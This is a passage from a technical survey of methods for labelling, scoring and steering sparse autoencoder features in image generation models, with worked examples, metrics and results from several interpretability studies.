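If the random images are replaced with harder ones, such as eight cups in other colours and two blue plates, the scorer accepts the eight cups as well. Suppose that with a better label, "blue cups", the scorer rejects every inactive image but misses one active image, in which the cup is closer to turquoise.

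| Label | Inactive images | Active images accepted | Inactive images accepted | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cups" | Random | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "blue cups" | Random | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "cups" | Similar | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "blue cups" | Similar | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

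With random negatives, the two labels have the same balanced accuracy. With similar negatives, the broad label's score falls to 0.60, not far above the 0.50 that a scorer would get by accepting everything. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both chose their negatives the same way. With an image generator, a researcher can produce similar negatives on demand by changing one word of a prompt and checking that the feature is inactive.

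A test set in which half the images activate the feature also overstates the precision a label would have in use. Suppose the feature were active on only 10 of 1,000 images, and the scorer using the label "cups" again accepted one in ten inactive images. It would accept 10 active and 99 inactive images, so precision would drop to 0.09, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.95.

Some studies report F1, which combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label features in language models that accept images, and computed F1 from a classification task on held-out examples. One feature, labelled "facing direction relations", scored 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that every image activates a feature already gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of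 them do.

### Looking below the strongest activations

Crowd workers labelled one unit in the living-room GAN "sofa" after viewing the 20 images that activated it most. The automatic method measured overlap on 1,000 images, where the unit was mostly active on ceilings, and labelled it "ceiling". Bau and colleagues count "ceiling" among the five labels that raters judged inaccurate, but it arguably describes more of the unit's activity than "sofa" does. The raters saw only the strongest activations, so they missed the unit's weaker activity, as would any labeller that relies on top images.

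Labelling from top images alone is still common. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which is about recognising unfamiliar images rather than generating them, GPT-5.5 receives the 25 images that most activate a feature and writes a label for what they share. A stronger explainer may describe those 25 images better, but it still has no evidence of what activates the feature more weakly.

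For SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues showed the explainer, GPT-4o, images from a wider range of activation levels. It first received five images on which the feature was inactive, then a series in order of rising activation, and finally the five images that activated the feature most strongly. In the published prompt, the series has nine steps, from 10% to 90% of the maximum activation. Each active image came with a copy in which the inactive regions were masked. GPT-4o could reason for up to 400 words before giving a label of at most 15 words. All the images came from 50,000 random prompts.

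Using one image from each activation level works best if the feature has one meaning that gets stronger. But one image per level is little evidence. If the 30% image shows something different from the 90% image, the explainer has no basis for deciding whether the difference is an oddity or a second meaning. The group also told GPT-4o that the strongest images should give the clearest clues, which biases its explanation towards the top of the range.

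The range also matters for scoring. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion models that generate text, combines the passages that activate each feature most strongly with weaker and random ones. GPT-4o-mini writes an explanation from passages with the activations marked, then predicts which unmarked passages should activate the feature. The same design would suit image features, as long as the researcher sets the threshold for "active" in advance.

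### Coincidences in the top images

Images that strongly activate a feature often share more than one property. GPT-4o labelled one SDXL Turbo feature "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". Two of the images that strongly activated it came from the prompts "A ball of yarn on a white background" and "Two balls of colored wool are on the white surface". Yarn is the more natural interpretation, but based on these prompts the feature could equally respond to small objects on white. A few images of yarn on a dark table and of other objects on white would show which interpretation is right. Five unrelated reference images might include neither kind.

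Masks and blue paint help when the coincidental detail is in a different part of the picture from the area that activates the feature. If the feature is active only on the wool, its map excludes the white surface. This helps only if the explainer uses the map, and MILAN sometimes described the surroundings instead. For example, it labelled a vision-transformer unit "athletes" when a person had labelled it "the crowd". Maps are less useful for lighting or artistic style, which can spread over the whole picture.

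In the models Batra and colleagues studied, which receive an image and a question, a feature that seems to respond to spatial relations might only be responding to words such as "left" in the question. To test this, they kept the images and replaced the questions with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged. About 60% of the candidate spatial features remained active. A researcher could run a similar test on an image generator by rewording the prompt while keeping the picture's content much the same.

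Shabalin and colleagues warn that their pipeline may pick up simple properties such as colour, and they cite work that found interpretable SAE features in transformers with random, untrained weights. They leave the question for later study. A useful control would be to label features from an untrained copy of FLUX using the same pictures. If those labels scored as well as the ones from the trained model, the scores would mostly reflect regularities in the pictures and would be weak evidence of what FLUX had learned.

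Another way to separate a feature from the things that usually appear with it is to activate it artificially, which is called steering, and describe the result. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a vision encoder, which processes images but does not generate them. It got its best explanations by combining steering with the images that most strongly activate the feature.

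### Features without a ready word

Surkov and colleagues found GPT-4o's labels satisfactory for only one of the four blocks they studied, down.2.1, whose features strongly affect the picture's composition. Its labels included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", but also the much vaguer "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The researchers attribute the poor labels in the other three blocks to their features' subtler effects. They could describe some of those features themselves, such as one for the bottom right part of faces and another for the border of the image. Both depend on position, which is easy to miss when the most obvious similarity between the images is that they contain faces.

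For these blocks, the group used measurements that need no label. It took ten images from the top 5% for each feature and measured their similarity with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. The average was 0.70 to 0.74 in the three blocks, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. The images clearly had something in common, but the similarity score doesn't identify what. A second measurement showed that the pixels that activated a feature differed less in colour in up.0.1 than in any other block, which supported the group's impression that up.0.1 handles colour and texture.

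A different remedy is to reuse labels from a language model. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the slow progress of SAEs in vision mainly to the difficulty and ambiguity of labelling visual concepts. They worked on a vision-language model, in which a small network called a projector converts image information into vectors for the language model. They constrained the projector so that the image vectors mapped onto the labelled features of an existing text SAE. Using those features to remove or replace specific objects in the model's representation of a scene, they improved on vision-only baselines by 35% for removal and 47% for replacement.

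That success suggests that the borrowed labels often named the right objects, but it comes from a model trained to fit the text features. FLUX was not trained this way. Shabalin and colleagues think it likely that its text and image streams share features. If so, a label from the text side might help to name an image feature. But Mazur and colleagues found that FLUX can represent "without" on the text side with almost no effect on the picture, which suggests that the match would be incomplete.

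### When one model writes and marks the label

When Gemini is both explainer and scorer, the scoring can miss errors in how it perceives images. If Gemini mistakes one breed of dog for another, it can put the wrong breed in the label and then confirm that label on each test image. Hard negatives would not expose the error unless Gemini could tell the two breeds apart. Using a different model as scorer removes mistakes that only one model makes, but two models trained on similar data may share others. Batra and colleagues added a light manual review.

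Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the labels and CLIP to measure how similar each label was to the images that strongly activated its feature. The average similarity was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images. To estimate the highest score they could expect, they generated an image from each label and compared the two, which gave 0.25. The labels' score was roughly 70% of the way from the random baseline to that estimated maximum. However, CLIP similarity is a coarse measure, and a label that is slightly too broad may score almost as well as a precise one.

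Their other test used no model judge. For each label, they found the 100 prompts closest to it in meaning among 1.5 million, generated the images with SDXL Turbo, and checked whether the feature activated. On average, it was active somewhere in 60% of the images, compared with 6% for a random baseline. It was active over more than a tenth of the picture in 40% of the images, and over more than three-tenths in 27%.

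The 60% is an average with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across features, so some labels predicted activity far better than others. Some of the misses occurred because SDXL Turbo did not follow the prompt, not because the label was wrong. The test is good at catching labels that are too broad. If a feature responded only to blue cups but was labelled "cups", most prompts based on the label would leave it inactive. The test would miss a label that is too narrow. If a feature responded to every cup but was labelled "blue cups", almost every prompt based on the label would activate it, and the label would score nearly perfectly. Detection scoring would catch that error through low recall, as long as the active images included cups of other colours.

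## Labelling a feature from images made to reveal it

The images that most activate a feature come from whatever prompts or photographs a researcher happened to run, and they may fit several labels. Researchers can also make images to identify one feature, either by searching for an image that activates it very strongly or by switching the feature on and looking at what changes.

### Where activating images fall short

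A feature's top images can share several properties without showing which one the feature represents, as with the balls of yarn on white surfaces in SDXL Turbo. Gu, Beattie and colleagues found the same problem in vision encoders applied to photographs of birds and cars (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026). The top images for one feature all showed birds with pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a label about the tail's pose or about birds in flight. They strengthened the feature and used a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. The tail became whiter, which favoured the label about colour.

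Activation maps can also mislead. Because attention mixes information between patches, the patch where a feature is most active may not contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "Despair" feature in a CLIP vision encoder that was most active on a patch of background floor. When they traced the activation back to the input, it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only if there was also a frowning face. An explainer given only the most active patch would have described the floor. The researchers checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found such mismatches in about 14% at layer 22 but very few before layer 9. The late blocks of FLUX may have the same problem.

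### Labels for causes and labels for effects

A feature may need one label for the inputs that activate it and another for its effects on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a language model feature that is active mainly on text about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two labels make sense together because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

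The group tested separately whether a label described what activates a feature and how the feature affects output. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random others, and a model judge picked the set of output that best fitted the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one set of SAE features in Gemma 2, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49.2% of the time, while labels based on the words a feature promotes passed 54.9% or 56.5% of the time, depending on the method. Labels based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

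Some features have a simple label for either the inputs that activate them or their effect on the output, but not for both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that language-model features whose activity matches a concept well are often relatively ineffective for steering the model towards that concept.

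In image generators, the images that activate a feature seem to be a better guide to its effects, at least for simple edits. In *D-Scope*, which studied the diffusion transformers SANA and PixArt, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a request such as "red dress" with the 64 image patches that most activated each feature, then steered with the best-matching feature. On average, this moved the target region towards the request with every dictionary they tried. The best dictionaries achieved up to 86% of the gain from a direction computed using a finished target image. However, they chose the most successful steering strength separately for each case, which makes a positive result more likely. A better match to the request didn't reliably reduce unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture.

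### Searching for an image that activates the feature

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted a method from image classifiers to diffusion models. The original method repeatedly adjusts an image to raise one feature's activation. Their version, latent visualization by optimization (LVO), adjusts a latent instead. They tested it with an existing SAE on a layer in the upsampling half of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on images in 50 artistic styles.

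LVO first chooses which timesteps to visualise, since covering all 1,000 would produce too many images to use. Across a large set of images, it counts how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each timestep, then picks up to three peaks at least 100 timesteps apart. It makes a separate visualisation for each peak because a feature may have different roles early and late in generation.

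The search needs a starting image, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski generate by steering the feature at the timesteps where it is active. They then encode that image as a latent $z$. When they started from random noise instead, all 12 features and raw channels they compared gave noisy, uninterpretable images.

The search uses gradient ascent. For each number in $z$, the computer works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the feature's activation, then changes every number slightly in the direction that increases it. It does this 100 times, which takes about a minute per feature on one GPU. Working on pixels was about ten times slower because every update also had to pass through the image encoder.

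At an intermediate timestep, the U-Net normally processes a partly noisy latent. LVO therefore adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ before each update, in the proportion that the model's schedule sets for that timestep:

$$\max_z\; f_i\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right) - \mathcal{R}(z)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the clean latent remains at timestep $t$. The added noise improved some visualisations and made others worse, so the researchers ran the search with and without it and kept the better image.

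The last part is regularisation, which discourages images that activate the feature strongly but look like static. LVO slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the latent before each pass, so a pattern that depends on the exact position of each value gains little. It also weakens the fine-grained part of each update. For SAE features, the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the latent within the range that the image decoder can handle:

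$$\mathcal{R}(z) = 0.5\,\text{mean}\!\left(\max(|z|-3,\,0)^2\right) + 0.5\left(|\text{mean}(z)| + |\text{sd}(z)-1|\right)$$

A value of 2 in the latent adds nothing to the first term, while a value of 5 adds 4 before averaging. The second term keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1.

### Judging the optimised images

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the optimised images by eye, comparing them with activating images and steered images, because there is no accepted measure of whether a picture is interpretable. The images for several SAE features showed recognisable subjects, including human figures, roses, cables and waterfall foam. Those for raw channels from the same layer were less recognisable. One channel's optimised images mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and its activating images showed dogs, cats and bears.

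These are promising case studies, but the paper reports only that "many" SAE features gave clear images, without giving a proportion. The researchers also chose the settings whose results looked best to them. With weak regularisation, one feature produced a muddy texture like a crowd. Stronger regularisation produced cables instead, which matched the activating images. The researchers could see those images when they chose the settings, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. In a blind test, a VLM could use the optimised images for one feature to pick out that feature's activating images from those of several other features.

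### Asking a language model to describe a steered feature

Ferrando and colleagues labelled SAE features by steering the vision encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, without searching for or generating images. They gave the encoder a plain white image and added one feature's vector at every position in a middle layer. They then asked the VLM's language model to describe the "highlighted element" in one sentence.

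For comparison, the same model labelled each feature from the five images that activated it most, with either the inactive patches masked or the active ones highlighted. In a combined method, the group gave the model these five images and also steered the feature.

The group tested each label by generating images from it with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each score below is the probability that such an image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so an uninformative label would score about 0.5.

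| Evidence for the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images, masked | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top five images, highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Masked images and steering | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Highlighted images and steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone scored lowest, but adding it to the top images improved the score in all four comparisons. The gain depends on the feature's own direction. In a control on 1,000 Gemma 3 features, steering with random directions of the same length gave a score of 0.44.

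The test and the group's other three measures all compare labels with images or regions that activate the feature, so they measure how well a label describes the feature's causes. None of them tests a label against the feature's effects, where steering should have an advantage.

The test may also miss a common fault in labels from top images. For one feature, the top images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries, and the combined method led to "Flowering tree branch". If the feature represents branches, the first label is wrong, but a picture generated from that label would still contain a branch and could activate the feature.

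Ferrando and colleagues examined this bias in the 300 features where labels from steering and labels from top images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For InternVL3, highlighted images produced an animal label for 125 features that steering had labelled as background, and masked images did so for 19. Adding steering reduced these numbers to 117 and 13. The rate across all features is probably much lower, because the group chose these 300 for their large differences.

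Steering was particularly good at finding low-level features, such as textures and repeating patterns. It also gave labels for converging perspective lines and blurred backgrounds that suggest depth. In most comparisons, labels from top images scored better when they were close in meaning to the steering labels. A pipeline could therefore accept labels the two methods agree on and test the rest further.

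### Adapting the method to an image generator

A diffusion model has no attached language model to describe its activations. The nearest equivalent would be to steer a feature while the model generates an image, then have a separate VLM describe the result. Surkov and colleagues have shown that the steering step works in SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1[schnell], where adding one feature's vector to a chosen region recognisably changes the image.

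Image generators have no direct counterpart to the white image, however. Even with an empty prompt, a generator turns its random start into some image, and the VLM might describe that image instead of the feature's effect. The VLM would need the usual pairs of images with and without the intervention, from several starts and prompts. A visual version of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test could then check the label by having a VLM choose which of three sets of steered images fits it.

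Gu and colleagues offer some evidence, again from vision encoders, of how much such pictures might help. They asked GPT-5.6-Terra which of two similar photographs activated a feature more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one encoder on bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time with only the top images. Adding pictures reconstructed from steered activations raised this to 68.2%, while adding low-activation images instead raised it to 73.0%. With all three kinds of image, it reached 74.8%. Adding the reconstructions to the other two kinds helped in seven of eight combinations of encoder and dataset, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points. A labelling pipeline with a limited budget should start with low-activation images, which also require no extra decoder.

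### One feature with conflicting evidence

The choice of evidence can change a feature's label, as feature 9984 shows. This feature comes from the SAE that Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The labels in the last column illustrate what an explainer might write.

| Images | What they have in common | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating | No shared object or texture, but a similar diagonal arrangement | "Varied scenes" |
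| Optimised | Colourful strokes from top left to bottom right | "Diagonal composition" |
| Steered | Grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal | "Grey-beige brushwork" |

"Diagonal composition" describes what activates the feature and "grey-beige brushwork" describes its effect on the image, so both labels could be right. The steering may also have been unsuitable, because composition depends on differences between parts of a picture, and adding the same vector everywhere may not create them.

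Comparing pictures with their mirror images would be a good test of the first label. Mirroring keeps the objects, colours and style but reverses the diagonal. A researcher could encode both versions, add the same amount of noise and measure the feature's activation. If the feature responds to the original diagonal, its activation should be lower in the mirrored version. To test the feature's effect on generated images, they could steer it only along a diagonal strip. Until such a test succeeds, there is little reason to expect that turning up feature 9984 will produce a diagonal composition.

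### Images outside the model's normal range

Optimisation and strong steering can put a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. The optimised images raised feature 9984 to between 7 and 10.6, although its normal maximum is 3 to 4. An image can also produce a high activation without being meaningful. The raw channel that gave a jumble of animal parts reached 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5.

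Steered images can be even further from normal. For SAE features, Szokalski and Modrzejewski settled on a steering strength of 500 times the feature's highest recorded activation. The search starts from a steered image, so some of what the steering adds may remain in the result. At one timestep, the optimised images for the human-figure feature were plain and resembled their starting images. The random start can leave traces too. A house-like shape that seemed to belong to one raw channel also appeared for unrelated channels with the same start. Researchers can catch this error by steering several features from each random start.

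Steering more strongly may add only side effects. When Xu and colleagues doubled the strength in one attempt to make a dress red, the dress didn't match the request any better, but the rest of the image changed nearly twice as much. In Gu and colleagues' encoders, steering a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The image may therefore not show the property the researchers tried to strengthen.

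An explainer can also invent content when its input is unusual. When shown the white image without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly described a blank space. Ferrando and colleagues used the largest version for their main Gemma results, so a "bird" label that comes only from steering needs a second check.

Detection scoring can test whether a label from optimised or steered images also holds for ordinary generated images. The search for an optimised image could also stop once the feature reaches its normal maximum, which would probably make the image less striking but more representative.

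## Changing features during generation

Researchers change features during generation to test the features' labels and for practical purposes, such as moving an object, blocking an artistic style or reducing bias. In each case, they have to decide which features to change, by how much, where in the image and at which denoising steps.

### The basic operations

Let $h_{ij,t}$ be the activation at image position $(i,j)$ and step $t$, $s_{ij,t}$ the coefficient of one feature there, and $f$ that feature's decoder vector. Most interventions on a feature then have the form

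$$h'_{ij,t} = h_{ij,t} + M_{ij,t}\, c_{ij,t}\, f$$

where $M$ is 1 at the positions and steps the researcher wants to change and 0 everywhere else. The choice of $c$ determines the operation. The table applies three operations to the toy activation from earlier, $h = (2.6,\ 1.8)$, which contains 3 units of "red" $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and 1 unit of "round" $(0.8,\ -0.6)$.

| Operation | $c$ | New activation |
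|---|---|---|
| Ablate "red" | $-s = -3$ | $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ |
| Scale "red" by $\alpha = 0.5$ | $(\alpha - 1)s = -1.5$ | $(1.7,\ 0.6)$ |
| Scale "red" by $\alpha = 2$ | $(\alpha - 1)s = 3$ | $(4.4,\ 4.2)$ |
| Add 2 units of "metal" $(-1,\ 0)$ | $2$ | $(0.6,\ 1.8)$ |

Ablating the "red" feature leaves exactly one unit of "round". Scaling a feature has no effect where it is inactive, so researchers have to add the feature's vector to introduce a new property.

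The last row shows how an addition can go wrong. When the toy encoder is applied to the new activation, "red" drops from 3 to 1.8, "round" disappears, and "metal" remains inactive, with a score of −0.6. The vectors for "red" and "metal" point in partly opposite directions, so adding one removes some of the other. In a layer with 1,280 dimensions, feature vectors can overlap less, but a strong addition can still unintentionally change other properties.

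Surkov and colleagues add a feature's vector to the original activation rather than to the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction error would also change the picture. To isolate a feature, they also run SDXL Turbo on an empty prompt and replace the block's whole update with a multiple of that feature's vector.

Many diffusion models need one more precaution. At each step they run the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

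$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose an intervention shifts the output of either pass by the same amount $\delta$. Applying it to both passes shifts the result by $\delta$, applying it only to the pass with the prompt shifts it by $w\delta$, and adding the feature in that pass while subtracting it in the other shifts it by $(2w-1)\delta$. With $w = 7.5$, a common setting, the shifts are $\delta$, $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$. Surkov and colleagues found the same order in SDXL. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both passes produced no visible texture, even at double strength. The other two methods worked, and adding in one pass while subtracting in the other worked best.

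### Measuring the change in an image

A good edit changes the intended property and leaves the rest of the picture the same. A control edit of similar size, such as adding a random direction or changing the same feature at an irrelevant position, should not produce the intended change. Without this control, a researcher can't tell whether the change depended on the feature or whether any edit that large would have caused it.

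The usual measure of whether the property changed is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a text. The score rises when the image fits the text better overall, but it doesn't always reflect which object has which property, so a red apple beside a blue cup may score much the same as a blue apple beside a red cup. A bad edit can also easily score well. Huang (2026), in *LOCUS*, a study of autoregressive generators, points out that an image filled with one colour passes a check for that colour. Huang therefore counted a colour edit as successful only if the edited image also stayed close to the unedited one.

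For preservation, many studies use LPIPS, which runs both images through a trained image network and compares the activations at matching locations:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_\ell \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\ell}_{ij} - \hat{y}'^{\,\ell}_{ij}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the normalised activation at layer $\ell$ and location $(i,j)$ of an $H_\ell$-by-$W_\ell$ grid, and the weights $w_\ell$ come from human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. LPIPS does not separate wanted from unwanted changes, so a large successful edit scores badly. It also penalises an object that has shifted slightly. DreamSim, a newer distance, addresses the second problem by giving more weight to layout and content. It was tuned on people's choices of which of two images looks more like a third. DreamSim still gives one number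 for the whole image, so a small unwanted detail may hardly affect the score. Computing either distance only outside the edited region gives a better test of preservation.

These scores can be misleading, as one of Prakash and colleagues' examples shows. They trained a small module to add spectacles to people and characters in SDXL Turbo's pictures. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", the module worked best in the upsampling blocks. That version had a CLIP score of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the unedited picture and 0.33 for the less successful edits in other blocks. It also had the highest LPIPS. The CLIP score measured similarity to a prompt that does not mention spectacles, so it did not measure whether the module had added them.

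### Choosing features by comparing two prompts

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, that chooses features automatically and needs no labels. It starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" (the source) and the same prompt with "bunny" (the target). SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same random start, and a segmentation model marks the pig and the bunny. RIEBench then scores each feature $\rho$ by

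$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{src}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{src}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{tgt}}}$$

where $s_\rho^{\text{src}}$ is the feature's average coefficient inside the pig's outline and $s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}$ its average inside the bunny's. Suppose a "snout" feature makes up 6% of the total activity in the pig and 1% in the bunny, a "long ears" feature 0% and 7%, and a "big eyes" feature 5% in both. (These figures are invented.) Their scores are 0.05, −0.07 and 0. The benchmark generates the bunny again while adding the features with the highest scores and subtracting those with the lowest, so the snout goes in, the long ears come out and the eyes stay.

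The prompts cover nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept the 296 in which both images showed the relevant properties and the segmentation was correct. The results therefore apply to cases where the generator had followed both prompts.

The group varied the number and strength of the transferred features and plotted CLIP similarity to the source prompt against LPIPS distance from the original image. At the same LPIPS distance, SAE features gave higher CLIP similarity than either MLP neurons or a simple steering method in every category except deleting an object, where it sometimes just moved to another part of the picture.

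The steering method did surprisingly well, though. It transfers the block's whole update inside the outlines and uses no dictionary. As the SAE edit transfers more features, it approaches this method, apart from the reconstruction error. The advantage of a dictionary is that a researcher can transfer only some of the features, such as those for a pig's snout but not the rest of the pig.

RIEBench also counts how often it selects features from each block. Most features for colour, material, background and style edits came from up.0.1, and most for the other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1. The result for down.2.1 is odd because Surkov and colleagues found that its features strongly affect composition when a person adds them by hand. This is probably because the paired images share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so their composition features are similar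 and score near zero. The counts show where two similar images differ inside the network, but they don't directly show which block has the most influence.

### Painting with features

RIEBench uses outlines from a segmentation model, but a person can also draw the region. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) introduced Paint with Ember, an app in which the user paints features onto a 16-by-16 grid and SDXL Turbo turns them into a picture. The app uses an SAE at the composition block, down.2.1. The SAE has 10,240 features, of which 10 are active per patch on average.

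Single features are too fine for this purpose. The company found no feature for a whole cat's head, for instance, only ones for parts and styles such as cat eyes or the fur around a cat's face. The app therefore groups features that occur together in an image, by non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$S \approx W H$$

$S$ has a row for each of the 256 patches and a column for each feature. $W$ gives the strength of each group at each patch, and $H$ gives the features that make up each group. Three to eight groups usually divide a picture most intuitively, for example into "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". A multimodal language model supplies those labels.

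Painting a horse sets entries in the horse's column of $W$, dragging it moves them, and erasing it sets them to zero. Editing a row of $H$ changes what a group contains, so a user can, for example, make a sailboat more like a ship with large sails. When the company painted with a "cat head" group, a cat's head appeared, but painting with only the strongest feature in that group produced a strange creature.

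Some features adapt to their surroundings. A feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress makes a monkey use its paws and a Minecraft figure use its block-shaped arms. A "squaring up to fight" feature painted between two animals turns them towards each other with bared teeth. These examples come from the company, which gives no success rates for them. The effects also depend on the rest of the input. In user tests, prompts that conflicted with the painting gave confusing results, so the public app uses the prompt only for style.

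Goodfire also found features for position, including one that is active only in the four corners of the image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled each feature from three images generated by steering that feature with an empty prompt. Its labels for position features were often misleading because a location has no appearance.

### When a change still takes effect

Paint with Ember runs a model that needs very few steps. When generation takes more steps, the timing of an edit matters as much as its location. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. They trained separate SAEs for the start ($t = 1$), middle ($t = 0.5$) and end ($t = 0$) of generation.

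To label the features, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and ran three vision models on them, one to list the objects, one to locate them and one to outline them. They didn't use a language model because they thought it would be costly and prone to bias and invented content. As in GAN Dissection, they named a feature after an object whose outline overlapped its active area, but their IoU threshold was ten times higher, at 0.5, and their list of objects was much more open. Each label is a list of nouns and cannot describe a style directly, so for styles they also looked at the top images themselves.

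These labels were good enough to predict the layout of a picture before the first step had finished. Object outlines predicted from bottleneck activations overlapped the final ones with an IoU of about 0.26. At that point, the model's own estimate of the image showed nothing recognisable.

To test whether the layout could still change, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. They found every feature with that object's name in its list, added those features inside the quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. A segmentation model then located the object's centre. They tested ten objects in all four quarters, so the centre would fall in the intended quarter 25% of the time by chance. For style, they added a "cartoon", "sea and sand" or "painting" feature everywhere in 1,000 images and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's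 words rose at all.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style similarity rose | Average rise | LPIPS after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early in generation, edits could still move objects, but adding a style feature rearranged the picture without giving it the style. In the middle stage, style edits worked and mostly preserved the layout. An attempt at this stage to move a book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was. In the final stage, edits changed only fine texture.

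The 78% for the final stage is less impressive than it looks, because an edit with no systematic effect would raise the similarity about half the time, and the average rise was tiny. The comparison of layouts is also uneven, because the researchers used a strength of 4,000 early on, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. A stronger edit in the middle might have moved more objects, although a strength of 400 was already distorting the picture. The researchers also matched style features across the three dictionaries by the similarity of their word lists, and poor matches could explain some of the early failures.

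Even so, other work supports the general order. When Surkov and colleagues intervened during different parts of a 25-step SDXL generation, features from the style block became effective later than features from the composition block. Starting the intervention later also preserved more of the original picture. Yeung and colleagues sorted their ReSAE features by when they changed most. Their examples include an early feature for a woman as the main subject, a middle one for the front of a house and a late one for necklaces on display. Of the eight late candidates, only the necklace feature had top images that shared an object, and they did not test any of the three example features by editing, so these examples add little to the intervention results.

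### Timing in autoregressive generators

Autoregressive generators also fix some properties before others. Huang studied Janus-Pro, which builds an image from 576 tokens, row by row from the top. A simple classifier identified colour from the model's activations 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and an SAE found 148 colour features. Huang also tried to override the colour in the prompt, for example by making a "blue car" red. Adding a colour direction to the earliest tokens worked in only 26.7% of trials, as often as adding a random direction. Adding the colour direction to the whole sequence worked almost every time.

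To find where in the sequence each property could still change, Huang took pairs of prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car" and copied the activations for part of the sequence from one generation into the other. Half of the images took on the copied count when the copy covered the first 48 tokens, and the copied position when it covered the first 84. Colour, size and material needed 163 to 232 tokens. Two other autoregressive models showed the same order.

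This could simply mean that colour changes when the model reaches the object's pixels, so Huang compared two equally long stretches of tokens. Changing features in the second quarter of the sequence instead of the first raised the success rate for colour and size from 29% to 58%, and lowered it for count and position from 62% to 52%. The combined difference of 39 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 78, so its size is very uncertain. In another test, the most effective region moved down the picture when the object did. Location in the image clearly matters, so the order for autoregressive models is only loosely comparable to the order of denoising steps.

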